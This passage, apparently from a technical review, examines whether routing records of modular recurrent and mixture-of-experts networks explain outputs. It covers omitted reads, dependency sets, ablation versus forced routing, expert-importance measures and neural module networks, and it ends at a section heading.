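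*MoM* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with recurrence over input steps that replaces a single recurrent memory with four. For each token, a router computes a score for each memory from the token's representation, and the model updates the two highest-scoring memories, along with a shared memory that is always active. Each memory has its own learned matrices for converting a token into what it stores, so the memories qualify as modules. Unlike in Goyal and colleagues' network, the router doesn't use the memories' contents to compute the scores. On tasks that require recalling details from a text, a version with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 36.0, compared with 32.3 for a single-memory model with the same kind of update. Some of that gain may come from having more memory.

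*Raven* (Afzal, Bick and colleagues, 2026) also uses top-k selection at each token, but its router selects storage slots. The slots have no parameters of their own, and every selected slot receives the same new content, though at different strengths. A record of Raven's selections would therefore show where the model wrote, but not which parts of the network did the computation. Since unselected slots stay unchanged, the record would also show when the model last changed each slot.

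Afzal and colleagues point out that sliding-window attention, which keeps only the most recent tokens, is a special case of the same scheme. It overwrites the slots in a fixed rotation, so its record of chosen slots would be identical for every text of the same length, whereas Raven's choices depend on the content. The researchers also left out the training penalty that usually pushes a mixture of experts to use its experts evenly, because they wanted Raven to reserve some slots for important details.

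The router in *MARCH* (2026) selects which past states the model reads. The model saves copies of its recurrent state at earlier points in the text, and at each token the router weighs these copies against a null option that contributes zero. The basic version uses soft selection, giving every copy some weight, and a variant uses top-k selection. In both, the ordinary recurrent update involves no routing. A record of MARCH's choices would list the past states the model read, but not which parameters processed the current token.

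### Choosing a branch for each token

*MoDr* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds on Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters and recurrence over depth. Huginn has two layers that prepare the input, four that it runs repeatedly, and two that produce the prediction. Zhang and colleagues made four variants, or branches, of the repeated part by adding small sets of trainable parameters to the same frozen ones. The trained parameters, including the router's, make up less than 0.2 per cent of the model, so the branches share nearly all their parameters.

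The router picks one branch for each new token, and that branch carries out all the repeated passes. The router scores every branch at every token so far, then averages each branch's scores. In a text of 200 tokens, each token contributes only 1/200 of the average, so the choice depends more on the whole context than on the latest token. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless observed the model switching branches while solving a problem.

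During training, Zhang and colleagues add a small bias to the scores of underused branches and subtract one from the scores of overused branches. The model selects the branch with the highest total, which isn't always the one with the highest original score. The router also reads Huginn's recurrent state, which starts as random numbers. If it does so before the first pass, the same prompt could lead to different branches on different runs unless the operator reuses the same random numbers.

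Zhang and colleagues compared their router with randomly chosen branches, a comparison missing from Kirsch and colleagues' experiment. Across six sets of mathematics problems, the model averaged 69.2 per cent with its router, 66.4 per cent when a random branch handled each token, and 67.9 per cent when the best single branch handled every token. The router's choices were therefore better than chance, but only about 1.3 percentage points better than always using the best branch. A model both trained and run with random branches did slightly better than the routed one on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

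### Choosing again on each pass

Other models combine recurrence over depth with a mixture of experts, so a router chooses experts for the same token repeatedly at the same layer. *UniPool* (2026) describes a test in which the model applies the router and the chosen expert twice in each layer. The same router can choose a different expert the second time because the first expert has changed the router's input.

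A modular recurrent network may often choose the same module at each timestep. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) reports that sharing a router across passes can produce nearly the same selection each time, which wastes much of the benefit of looping. It proposes LOOM, which gives each layer a separate router for every pass while the passes continue to share the experts. With this design, the experts' workloads differed more between passes. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* describes RMoE, a 2025 design that makes the router itself recurrent. A GRU carries routing information from one mixture-of-experts layer to the next, so each choice can depend on those made in earlier layers.

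*Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) measures the variety of choices. For each token and layer, it counts the different experts that the router selected over all passes and divides by k, the number selected per pass. If the router picks experts A and C on the first pass and A and B on the second, the token has used three different experts, which gives 3/2 = 1.5. Picking A and C both times gives 1. On 800 prompts that included mathematics and code, the average rose with the number of experts available. The count leaves out the order of the passes. A routing record for such a model would have to include that order, because running A and C before A and B can give a different output from running them in reverse order.

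## Modules left off the record that still shape the output

At each timestep, the network that Goyal and colleagues built first selects which modules will be active. Each active module updates its hidden state with its own LSTM or GRU, using the input it attended to. It then reads from the other modules' states and adds what it reads to its own. Inactive modules do neither and are left off the routing record, but they can still shape the output because active modules read their states.

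Mittal and colleagues set out these stages as two equations. In slightly simplified notation, the state of module k after its own update at timestep t is

u(k, t) = Fₖ(input, h(k, t − 1)) if k is active,

u(k, t) = h(k, t − 1) if k is inactive,

and its state after reading from the others is

h(k, t) = u(k, t) + Σ wₖⱼ · vⱼ, summed over all modules j, if k is active,

h(k, t) = u(k, t) if k is inactive.

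Fₖ is module k's own LSTM or GRU, and vⱼ is a list of numbers computed from the state of module j. The weights wₖⱼ come from a softmax, so they are all positive.

### Four routes to the output

An inactive module's state doesn't change, so a module that was active only at the start of a long sequence can hold information from that moment for hundreds of timesteps without appearing in the record again.

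Active modules can read that information because the sum in the reading stage runs over all modules, active or not. Goyal and colleagues chose this design because they reasoned that a module with no use for the current input may still store context that other modules need later. Madan and colleagues kept it. In a network with four of six modules active, an active module would take a third of what it reads from the two inactive ones if all the softmax scores were equal. In Mittal and colleagues' stacked version, modules in neighbouring layers can also read an inactive module's state.

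The output layer also uses the states of inactive modules. At each timestep, the network concatenates the states of all its modules and computes its prediction from the result. In the copying experiments with six modules, each state had 100 numbers. With four modules active, 200 of the 600 numbers entering the output layer came from modules missing from the record for that timestep.

Finally, inactive modules affect which modules are active, because their scores count in the competition too. But this route carries much less information than the others. With four of six modules active, there are only 15 possible active sets, so the competition conveys less than four bits per timestep, and the record contains its result. If a tester holds the active set fixed, an inactive module's score has no further effect, but its state can still change what the active modules read and what the output layer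 receives.

### What "inactive" means in the software

The published implementation also runs modules that the record leaves out. According to the paper's appendix, the software computes updates for all the modules and then applies a mask so that only the active modules' states change. Counters in the modules would show all six running at every timestep, while the record listed four. The paper gives no reason for this choice, but graphics processors usually handle one large batch of identical operations more easily than a varying selection of small ones.

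The record therefore lists the modules that updated rather than all those that ran. This error is fairly harmless for an auditor, because the mask discards the extra results before anything uses them. It would matter more to someone using the record as evidence of how much computation the network had done.

Software that skipped the masked updates would still have to run part of every module. Each module has its own matrix for computing the query used in the competition, and two more that turn its state into the keys and values that other modules read. The network needs all three even when the module is inactive, so whether an inactive module "ran" depends on whether one counts only its LSTM or all of its parameters.

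### Copying digits without communication

Goyal and colleagues tested how much the reading between modules matters by training networks without it on the copying task. The modules still competed for the input, but could not read from one another. The table compares the errors of networks with six modules:

| Active modules | With communication, 50 blanks | With communication, 200 blanks | Without, 50 blanks | Without, 200 blanks |
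|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.7 | 5.0 |

With four active modules and no communication, the network learned part of the task at the gap length it trained on, 50 blanks, but failed completely at 200, where its error of 5.0 was the worst in the series. Across nine configurations without communication, errors ranged from 0.2 to 3.3 with 50 blanks and from 0.56 to 5.0 with 200.

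The networks in these ablations trained for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), compared with 150 for the main results. The shorter training probably doesn't explain the difference, because networks with nine modules and full communication in the same ablations never had an error above 0.24.

The ablation removed all reading between modules, including reads from one active module to another, so it doesn't show how much of the necessary information came from inactive modules. It also compares networks trained with and without communication. A network trained without it may have found a poor solution, which is little evidence of what a particular read carried in a network trained with it. But the record omits all of these reads, whichever modules they came from, and the networks needed them to copy the digits.

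In *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks*, Willems, Sun and Schuller (2026) interfered with communication in SyncNet, a network they had already trained to answer questions about images. Its image modules send messages through one shared channel to a separate module, which gives the answer without direct access to the image. Each module has a phase, a direction that changes as the network runs, and the strength at which it receives another module's message depends on how well their phases match.

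SyncNet has no hard selection, so every module runs at every step. Giving all its image modules the same phase, without changing their messages, cut accuracy from 72.9 per cent to chance on SQOOP, a set of yes-or-no questions about the relative positions of two objects. A version trained from scratch to match modules by content instead of phase scored 70.2 per cent, so a network can do about as well without phases. But the network trained with phases clearly depended on how strongly each module received the others' messages. A record of which modules ran would be identical for the working network and the broken one.

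### Tracing an answer back

For example, a network might have three modules, A, B and C, with one active at a time. It reads a digit, then a blank, then a signal to repeat the digit.

| Timestep | Input | Active set | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | A | A stores the 7 in its state. |
| 2 | blank | B | B updates its state, and A's state stays the same. |
| 3 | signal | C | C reads A's state, and the network outputs 7. |

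For the timestep that produced the answer, the record lists only C, which never received the digit from the input. If the first input had been 4, A would have stored a 4 and the network would have answered 4, but the record would still have been A, B, C.

The record does list A at timestep 1, when A made its contribution, but nothing in the record connects that entry with the answer. A reader who knows only the three letters can't tell whether C used something from A, from B, from both or from neither.

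The dependency set supplies the missing connection. It contains every pair of module and timestep from which information could have reached a given output. Let D(k, t) be the set for the state of module k after timestep t, and let D(k, 0) be empty for every module. At each timestep:

1. For each active module k, let E(k, t) be D(k, t − 1) with the pair (k, t) added. For each inactive module, let E(k, t) be D(k, t − 1) unchanged.
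2. For each active module k, let D(k, t) be E(k, t) combined with E(j, t) for every module j that k reads. For each inactive module, let D(k, t) be E(k, t).
3. For the output, combine the sets D(j, t) of all the modules j that the output layer reads.

Suppose C's read of A at timestep 3 is the only read between modules, and the output layer reads only C. After timestep 1, A's set is {(A, 1)} and the other two are empty. After timestep 2, B's set is {(B, 2)}. At timestep 3, C's set becomes A's set plus C's own update, or {(A, 1), (C, 3)}. This set includes A's storage of the digit and correctly excludes B.

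With soft communication, every active module puts some weight on every other module. B then reads A at timestep 2, so its set becomes {(A, 1), (B, 2)}, and C reads both A and B at timestep 3. The dependency set is now the entire record, {(A, 1), (B, 2), (C, 3)}, and it includes B even if C gave B's state a weight of only 0.001.

The same thing happens in a network of any size. Together, the modules' sets always contain every update so far, so when an active module reads from all of them, its own set becomes complete. In the copying test with 200 blanks, a sequence lasts roughly 220 timesteps. With four modules active at each timestep, the dependency set of the last digit has about 880 pairs and includes every update on the record.

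Sparse communication alone would not shrink the set, because an output layer that reads the joined states of all the modules combines all their sets, which adds B back. A stricter definition would also count influence on selection. C was active at timestep 3 partly because A and B had lower scores, and those scores depended on the states of A and B.

Information shared between objects can strongly affect which modules a model chooses. *Reusable Slotwise Mechanisms* (2023) describes a model that predicts how objects move by choosing a module for each one. With the shared context masked, the model assigned the same module to four of the five objects.

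The dependency set is an upper bound on what mattered, because it includes every pair that could have influenced the output, however slightly. Finding out which pairs did influence it requires interventions such as ablation.

### One state for all modules

In the modular GRU of Kirsch and colleagues, unchosen modules cannot affect the output in some of these ways. The modules have no hidden states of their own, and the chosen ones all write to a single shared state. An unchosen module therefore holds nothing that other modules could read, and the network does not need to run it. Within one timestep, the record includes every module that contributed to the new state.

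But modules are not the only parts that update the state. A GRU also has two gates, which in this design run at every word and never appear in the record. One gate scales the old state before the modules receive it, and the other mixes their result with the old state:

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) · hₜ₋₁ + zₜ · cₜ,

where cₜ is the combined output of the chosen modules and zₜ contains gate values between 0 and 1. Suppose that one number in the old state is 2 and the chosen module proposes 5. With a gate value of 0.9 the new number is 4.7, and with a gate value of 0.1 it is 2.3. The record has the same entry in both cases, although in the second the module hardly changed the state.

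Each gate uses a matrix the same shape as a module's, so when the controller picks one module, the gates together apply about twice as many weights as the recorded module.

The dependency set is as large as before, because the shared state can carry information from every module the controller has chosen so far. It is also harder to narrow down, because the modular GRU mixes the contributions of earlier modules in the same few numbers, whereas in Goyal and colleagues' network a reader can look at A's state separately from B's.

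### Everything around the experts

In a mixture-of-experts language model, an expert that the router leaves out for a token stores nothing and adds nothing for that token. The gaps in the record come from the rest of the model. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, describe the residual stream, a list of numbers that the model keeps for each token and adds to in every layer:

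new stream = old stream + attention update + expert update.

A routing record lists the experts the router picked. It omits the layer's input, carried forward by the residual connection, and the attention update, both of which reach the next layer whichever experts are picked. This probably helps explain why, in *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), removing the seven highest-weighted active experts from one layer of the model OLMoE usually raised its prediction error only slightly.

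The attention update also makes the dependency set very large. It brings in information from earlier tokens, whose residual streams already contain the updates of the experts that processed them. If a model with 61 layers and six chosen experts per layer, like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, used ordinary attention over a text of 1,000 tokens, the prediction after the last token could depend on about 360,000 of the 366,000 entries in the record. The only exceptions are the final-layer entries for the earlier tokens, because no later layer passes those results on.

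Attention is not on the record, but it also affects the router scores that determine which experts are recorded. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed one attention head (one of several attention mechanisms that work side by side in a layer) in a Qwen language model. The average probability that the router gave to its top four experts fell by 54 per cent, and a score for how highly the model ranked the correct answer fell by 29 per cent. The researchers considered this head important, so most heads may matter much less.

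Much of what the experts process also has no effect on the router's scores. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) splits the residual stream into a part that affects the scores and a part that cannot. The split is possible because the router computes each score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream. A model with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's dimensions and a router of this kind would have 384 scores and 7,168 numbers, so at least 6,784 independent directions in the stream, or about 95 per cent, could change without altering any score in that layer. The experts still receive that content. As with the digits 7 and 4, two tokens could have identical entries in the record while the experts processed quite different information.

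Routing records also omit shared experts, which run for every token. A record could list them, but the entry would always be the same. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (2025), which trained small mixtures to imitate one layer of a language model, gives some evidence that shared experts are useful. When all 256 neurons belonged to routed experts, the mixture failed to reproduce 2.97 per cent of the variation in the layer's output. With half the neurons in a shared expert, the figure was 2.28 per cent. This small experiment did not test a full language model, but it suggests one reason designers use shared experts.

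Researchers who study routing don't necessarily expect it to explain a whole model. *RouterInterp*, for example, presents its method as one to combine with existing techniques for interpreting attention, feed-forward parts and intermediate representations.

### Logging the reads as well

One possible fix is to record more. If the log for the three-module network also noted that C read A and that the output layer read C, anyone could compute the dependency set {(A, 1), (C, 3)} from it, and the log would again be complete with respect to the modules.

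A log of reads would take considerable space for Goyal and colleagues' network. Its communication uses four attention heads, so with four of six modules active, each timestep involves 4 × 6 × 4 = 96 weights. At two bytes each, they take up 192 bytes, compared with four bits for the active set. That is about a sixth of the 1,200 bytes needed to store the full states of all six modules.

Those 96 weights would not narrow the dependency set either, because all of them are positive. An auditor would have to decide which ones are small enough to ignore, but in the dispute over attention weights, Jain and Wallace found that a weight's size could be a poor guide to its importance.

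Goyal and colleagues mention that top-k selection could also make communication sparse. If each head read from two of the six modules, the others would get a weight of exactly zero. Each head would have 15 possible pairs, so the 16 choices made at each timestep would fit in eight bytes. This would help only if the output layer also stopped reading every module. The researchers tried adding an attention layer at the output, which seemed to improve results, but they left it out of the networks they reported. Unless that layer were also sparse, its weights would again connect every module to every output.

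In a language model, the number of attention reads grows much faster with text length than the routing record does. Over a text of 1,000 tokens, one ordinary attention head computes about 500,000 weights. Logging one head in each of 61 layers would produce about 30 million weights, compared with 366,000 expert numbers in the routing record. These models have many heads per layer, so a full log would be larger still.

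Even a complete log of reads omits the content passed between the modules. In the three-module network, the log would be the same whether A had stored a 7 or a 4. To find out which, a reader would need A's stored state, or the original input and the means to run the network again.

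## Whether the chosen modules made a difference

A dependency set lists the recorded updates that could have reached an output. Ablation and forced routing can both help a tester find out which of those updates mattered, but the two interventions can lead to opposite conclusions.

### Two identical modules

Suppose a network has two modules, A and B, and runs one of them at each word. Its router ignores the words and picks A at odd positions and B at even ones. Training has left A and B with identical parameters, and each doubles the number in the hidden state. If the state starts at 3, it becomes 6, 12, 24 and 48 over a four-word sentence, and the routing record is A, B, A, B.

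A tester who intervenes only at the third word gets these results:

| Intervention at the third word | Final output |
|---|---|
| None | 48 |
| Replace A's output with zero | 0 |
| Skip A and pass the state on unchanged | 24 |
| Run B in place of A | 48 |

Both forms of ablation ruin the output, so the network needed a module at that point, but not A in particular. Forced routing at any of the four words leaves the output unchanged, and all 16 possible records give 48, so the choice of modules made no difference. The record is accurate, but it is the same for every other four-word sentence.

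Forced routing is usually the more useful test for someone reading a routing record. An A in the record means that module A ran and module B did not, but if B would have done equally well, that fact explains nothing about the output.

The table also shows that "removing" a module can mean several things. In a top-k mixture of experts, a tester who tries to remove an expert may end up carrying out forced routing instead. In the earlier example with scores of 2.0, 0.1, 1.0 and −1.0, the router picked A and C. If a tester blocks C, the router may replace it with B, which has the next-highest score. B then gets a weight of about 0.13, and A's weight rises from 0.73 to 0.87.

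### When another module fills the gap

Ablation can also make a module look unimportant when it wasn't. Suppose modules A and B are both active, each outputs 1 when it detects a verb, and the next layer responds fully to any total of 1 or more. Removing either module alone still leaves a total of 1, so the result changes only when both are removed. A tester who ablates one module at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although together they determined the output.

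Testing modules in pairs would show this, but the number of tests grows quickly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's record for a single token has 366 entries, which make 66,795 pairs.

In this example, B does exactly what it did before, and its contribution was more than the network needed. In other cases, A's absence can change the input to a later module, whose output may then change in a way that makes up for some of the loss.

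There is good evidence that trained networks use more modules than they need. *EAT* (2026), which describes a method for running mixtures of experts with less computation, reports that layers 0 to 23 of a model needed only about 1.3 to 1.5 active experts, while layers 24 to 30 needed all or nearly all of their usual number. Many of the record's entries for the lower layers would therefore probably fail an ablation test.

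Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, found similar redundancy in a small language model that chooses and runs experts three times in each layer. The successive updates pointed in much the same direction. Stopping each token's processing once an update was relatively small cut the experts' computation by 25 per cent and raised perplexity by only 0.12 per cent.

These results establish redundancy, but not active compensation. To show active compensation, a tester would have to compare the remaining experts' outputs before and after the removal.

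Whether an expert is redundant also depends on the text. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, counted how often gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, used each expert on one handwritten paragraph. They then kept only the 12 most-used of the 32 experts in the last layers. When they did this to two layers, the model's prediction error rose by less than 10 per cent on prompts, but it rose substantially when the test text included answers to the prompts. An auditor who had tested only prompts would have wrongly concluded that the model could do without the other 20 experts in each layer.

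### Masking one module at a time

Goyal and colleagues ran an ablation of this kind on modular recurrent networks that predict videos of handwritten digits bouncing off the edges of a 64 × 64 pixel frame. The networks had four or five modules, of which two to four were active. Each network received five real frames and then predicted the next 25 on its own, and they repeated this with each module masked in turn.

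The researchers hoped that masking one module would have little effect on the network, because they wanted modules that didn't depend on one another. This is a reasonable aim for a robust network, but it conflicts with using the routing record as an explanation. If removing any one module leaves the prediction intact, then no single module was necessary for it. An auditor would prefer that removing a module spoil one identifiable part of the prediction, such as the path of one digit, and leave the rest intact.

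Goyal and colleagues concluded that the modules came to depend on one another unless few were active. Their examples of this dependence came from networks with three of four, three of five and four of five modules active. They published only sample frames, with no measured error, so the size of the effect is unknown. They also masked each module for a whole run, which doesn't test whether any particular entry in the record mattered.

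LSTMs, Transformers and other designs all failed to produce anything meaningful after the same kind of masking. This comparison is hard to interpret, since an ordinary LSTM has no modules and no part that obviously corresponds to one.

### Finding a function by deleting weights

An ablation can be much finer than a whole module. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, searched ordinary networks, which have no router, for the individual weights that carry out a given function. Their method has four steps:

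1. Train the network on a full task, then freeze its weights.
2. Choose a narrower task, such as one of two sums that the network has learned to do.
3. Learn a mask that keeps or deletes each weight. Training favours masks that do well on the narrower task and penalizes keeping weights.
4. Test the network with only the kept weights, and then with only the others.

Running the network with only the kept weights tests whether they are enough to perform the function, and deleting them tests whether the function depends on them. The mask has to either keep each weight unchanged or delete it, because a mask that could rescale weights might create a function the network had never learned.

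In one experiment, an LSTM received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to output a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. It could have learned addition once and used it for both sums.

| Weights in use | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those found for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| All except those found for a + b | 2% | 100% |

There are 100 possible answers to each sum, so an accuracy of one per cent is no better than guessing. The LSTM had learned addition twice, in almost completely separate weights, so two parts of the network computed the same function, as with modules A and B. But neither part could replace the other, because each had its own inputs and outputs. A duplicate can compensate for a missing part only if it receives the same information and can pass on its result.

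Csordás and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks rarely reuse a function because it is hard to train them to send data to a shared part without also changing the data. A router could in principle help, but training doesn't guarantee that it will send similar problems to the same module.

They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs and deleted only the weights that a single class required. Accuracy on that class fell sharply, while accuracy on the other classes fell only a little. Without the weights specific to airplanes, for example, a network tended to misclassify airplanes as birds or ships, which also often appear against a blue background. So even within one layer, some weights matter for one input and hardly matter for another. An entry such as "C" in a routing record refers to all of module C's weights, and ablating the whole module can't show which of them affected the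 output.

### Networks with fixed or random routers

Another way to test how much routing matters is to train a network without a learned router. Hash routing, introduced in 2021, uses no learned router, and its designers found it competitive with the learned routers of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses hash routing in its first three layers.

Ternovtsii and Bilak compared several routers in language models that had 76 to 84 million parameters and were trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The "similarity" router in the table turns a token's internal representation into a list of 64 numbers and picks the experts whose own learned lists are closest to it.

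| Network | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Learned linear router | 32.76 |
| Learned similarity router | 33.93 |
| No experts, same computation per token | 34.49 |
| Similarity router with random, untrained values | 35.03 |
| Fixed formula based on position in the text | 36.04 |

Like the odd-and-even router in the example with identical modules, the position formula gives any two texts of the same length the same record, whatever their words. Yet perplexity was only about six per cent higher with the formula than with the learned similarity router. The gap is larger than the variation between repeated runs of the similarity router, but the researchers trained the networks with fixed routers only once.

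Both fixed routers did worse than the network with no experts. In that comparison, using different experts for different tokens helped only when the network learned how to choose among them. The linear router's lead is weaker evidence about the routing method, because it had more than five times as many routing parameters. When Ternovtsii and Bilak gave a similarity router as many parameters, its perplexity fell to 33.14.

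Experts that train alongside a fixed router adapt to the tokens it sends them. After training they may be quite different from one another, and swapping them could seriously harm performance even though the original assignment was arbitrary. A good score with a random router therefore doesn't show that the choice of expert hardly matters, and it gives little evidence of how forced routing would affect a finished network.

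Ternovtsii and Bilak also altered the model that chooses experts three times per layer, after it had been trained. They made its second and third choices use the token's original position instead of recomputing it. The model's own choices already overlapped by 97 per cent, so this replaced very few experts, but perplexity rose by 7.6 per cent, from 34.62 to 37.26. This is a bigger loss than the position formula caused in a network trained with it from the start. Some of it may have come from the experts' weights, because the change also held those fixed.

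### Steering towards an expert

In a companion paper, *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) tested individual experts in the same small models, which have 1,024 tiny experts in each of eight layers. Each expert measures how strongly the token's representation points in one direction and adds a multiple of one fixed list of numbers to the residual stream. Anyone can therefore label an expert by finding the words whose scores its list raises most. For one expert, these words included "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier", so the researchers called it temporal.

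They steered the router by adding an expert's position to the token's:

p′ = normalize(p + λc),

where p is the token's position, c is the expert's position, λ sets the strength, and normalizing rescales the result to a standard length. With λ = 1, steering towards a temporal expert raised the probability of temporal words by a median of 321 per cent over 44 prompts. This is a relative increase, equivalent to a rise from 1 per cent to about 4.2 per cent. The probability rose for 43 of the prompts, which included some with no connection to time, such as "The recipe calls for". Steering towards a geographic expert had a smaller effect, with a median increase of 56 per cent over 39 prompts.

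Steering shows that the choice of experts can change the output. But it moves the token closer to or further from every expert in the layer, so other experts may enter or leave the active set too. Steering also creates a run that would not otherwise have happened, so the figure of 321 per cent doesn't show how much the temporal expert contributed to a normal run whose record includes it.

Blocking a module comes closer to showing whether it made a difference. Ternovtsii and Bilak blocked one expert at a time, so the router had to choose from the others. Blocking a geographic expert lowered the probability of geographic words by 23.2 per cent on relevant prompts, and blocking a temporal one lowered the probability of temporal words by 33.7 per cent. Blocking an expert for numbers or for connectives such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely chose those experts on the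 test prompts.

The result for the temporal expert also gives some evidence against compensation. When the researchers blocked 99 of its neighbours along with it, the probability fell by 33.4 per cent, almost the same as before. If the neighbours had been compensating, blocking them should have made the probability fall further.

For comparison, the researchers blocked a random expert and found no effect. This is a weak comparison because the model uses at most 12 of a layer's 1,024 experts for a token, so a random expert was very probably inactive and blocking it would change nothing. Blocking another expert that the router had chosen would have been a fairer comparison, because it would show whether the geographic expert mattered more to geographic words than other active experts did.

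Two further interventions changed the experts themselves. For the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", setting the most heavily weighted expert in one layer to zero lowered the probability of "brain" from 15.6 to 3.9 per cent. Rewriting the geographic expert's contribution to the stream reduced the probability of geographic words by 45.8 per cent on relevant prompts and changed nothing on the control prompts.

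These experiments are among the clearest demonstrations that individual experts can affect a model's output, but the models are about 20,000 times smaller than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Ternovtsii and Bilak also designed the experts to be simple enough to label, and caution that the effects may differ in larger models with more complex experts.

### Experts that run often and experts that matter

Interventions require many extra runs, so it would be convenient if the routing record itself showed which experts mattered. Some methods for compressing language models assume that it does, at least roughly. *MC#* (2025) scores the importance of an expert as

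φᵅ · wᵝ,

where φ is how often the router chose the expert on a sample of text, w is the expert's average routing weight, and α and β set the balance between the two. An operator could compute this score from stored choices and weights without ablating anything.

*From Observation to Intervention* sets out a test for such scores: engineers who remove the lowest-scoring experts should mostly be removing those with the least effect on the output. It compares four measures of an expert's activity, including how often it runs and its average routing weight, with the effect of ablating the expert at individual tokens. The comparison covers only the model's prediction at the token where the expert is ablated, so it omits any effect on later tokens through attention.

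One of the models in that audit was Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B. *Attribution-Guided and Coverage-Maximized Pruning for Structural MoE Compression* (2026) ranked 50 of the model's experts by routing weight and 50 by how many tokens they processed. Neither ranking matched how much prediction error rose when each expert was removed. Removing some experts lowered the error, so the router had been choosing experts that made the model's predictions worse.

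The opposite mistake is also possible. *Awakening Dormant Experts* (2026) defines an expert's effect on a token as

Δℓ = ℓ(without the expert) − ℓ(with it),

where ℓ is the prediction error. If removing the expert lowers the probability of the correct word from 0.50 to 0.25, the error rises by about 0.69. Averaging this effect over difficult tokens picks out experts that are important for correct answers even though the router gives them low scores. The paper calls an expert of this kind "dormant" when the router passes it over in a context where it would help. A routing record doesn't list a dormant expert, but forced routing could reveal that choosing it would have changed the answer.

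In a large model, a tester can't try every alternative. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) describes a practical method and applies it to four open models. For each token, the method adds random noise to the 32 highest router scores and runs the experts that then score highest. Those 32 include every expert in a layer of gpt-oss-20b but only half of the 64 in a layer of OLMoE. For models like OLMoE, the results therefore cover only alternatives that the router already rated fairly highly, and a lower-ranked expert might change the output more.

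A tester also has to run the rest of the model with the changed choice and check whether the output changes. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* describes an experiment that gradually removes the stored routing state's contribution to the router's scores and counts how often the top two experts change. This count shows whether the stored state influenced the choice of experts. The experiment doesn't run the rest of the model with the new experts, so it doesn't show whether that choice influenced the output.

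Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, distinguished "domain" experts, which the router chooses often and confidently for a subject, from "driver" experts, whose router scores have a large effect on the output when disturbed. In each model they weakened one group at a time by multiplying its router scores by a factor below 1, such as 0.8. The scores on the GSM8K mathematics problems were:

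| Model | Original | Domain experts weakened | Driver experts weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 80.1% | 78.1% | 75.2% |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 84.6% | 81.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen-MoE | 81.2% | 80.4% | 75.0% |

Weakening the driver experts did more damage in all three models, as expected if frequent use is a poor guide to causal effect. But on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, weakening the domain experts did slightly more damage in two of the three models.

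Hu and colleagues didn't weaken a random group of active experts for comparison, so it's unclear how much of the loss would follow from disturbing any active experts. Lowering an expert's score can also push it out of the active set. Another expert then takes its place, and the test becomes forced routing. Oddly, in the mathematics results, strengthening the domain experts and strengthening the driver experts gave identical scores, to four decimal places, in every model. This could happen if the two groups contained the same experts, but then weakening them should also have given identical scores, and it didn't.

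## Whether a module does the job its name states

Ablation and forced routing can show that a module changed an output, but not what the module did. Learned experts have no names, but the designers of neural module networks name each module for its intended job, such as find, filter or count. The routing record of such a network is a short program in words anyone can read, so it is more likely than other records of chosen modules to serve as an explanation.

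### From a question to a program

Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, built a network that answers questions about images. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?", it works like this:

1. A standard grammar parser finds the relations between the words, and fixed rules turn them into a program.
2. Two "attend" modules, one for red things and one for circles, each turn the image into a heatmap with high values where they detect their target.
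3. A "re-attend" module for the word "above" shifts the circle heatmap upwards.
4. A "combine" module keeps the regions that are high in both heatmaps.
5. A "measure" module turns the combined heatmap into yes or no.

Later designs learned to choose the program too. The network in *Learning to Reason* (2017) predicts an expression such as count(relocate(find())) from the wording of the question, then assembles the modules to match.

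In both designs the program depends on the question and not on the image, so it can't explain why two images get different answers to the same question, and neither can a path chosen from a task label alone. To explain the difference, a reader has to look at what each module produced, and those outputs are useful only if the modules do what their names state.

The program also did not fully determine the answer in the 2015 network. Andreas and colleagues combined its result with the prediction of an LSTM that read only the question. The LSTM supplied grammatical information that the parser had discarded, and it let the network guess "brown" for a question about the colour of a bear.

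### What the final answer leaves open

These networks learn from examples that each consist of a question, an image and the correct answer. Training adjusts all the modules together until the network answers correctly, but the examples don't indicate where the red shapes are.

Suppose an image shows three dogs, two of them black, and the program is count(filter(black, find(dogs))). At least three divisions of labour give the correct answer:

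| | find | filter | count |
|---|---|---|---|
| As named | all three dogs | the two black dogs | 2 |
| Merged | the two black dogs | the same two dogs | 2 |
| Bypassed | arbitrary regions | arbitrary regions | 2, worked out from the image |

The program is the same in every row, and so is the reward in training.

Researchers know this problem from neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with written logical rules. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. Its "red light" detector could also respond to pedestrians, and every decision to stop would still be correct. The mistake becomes dangerous if engineers add a rule that lets the car proceed in an emergency when there are no pedestrians. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*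 (2026) traces such errors to symmetries in the rules. If the rules treat two concepts alike, the network can swap their meanings without breaking any rule.

### Checking the intermediate steps

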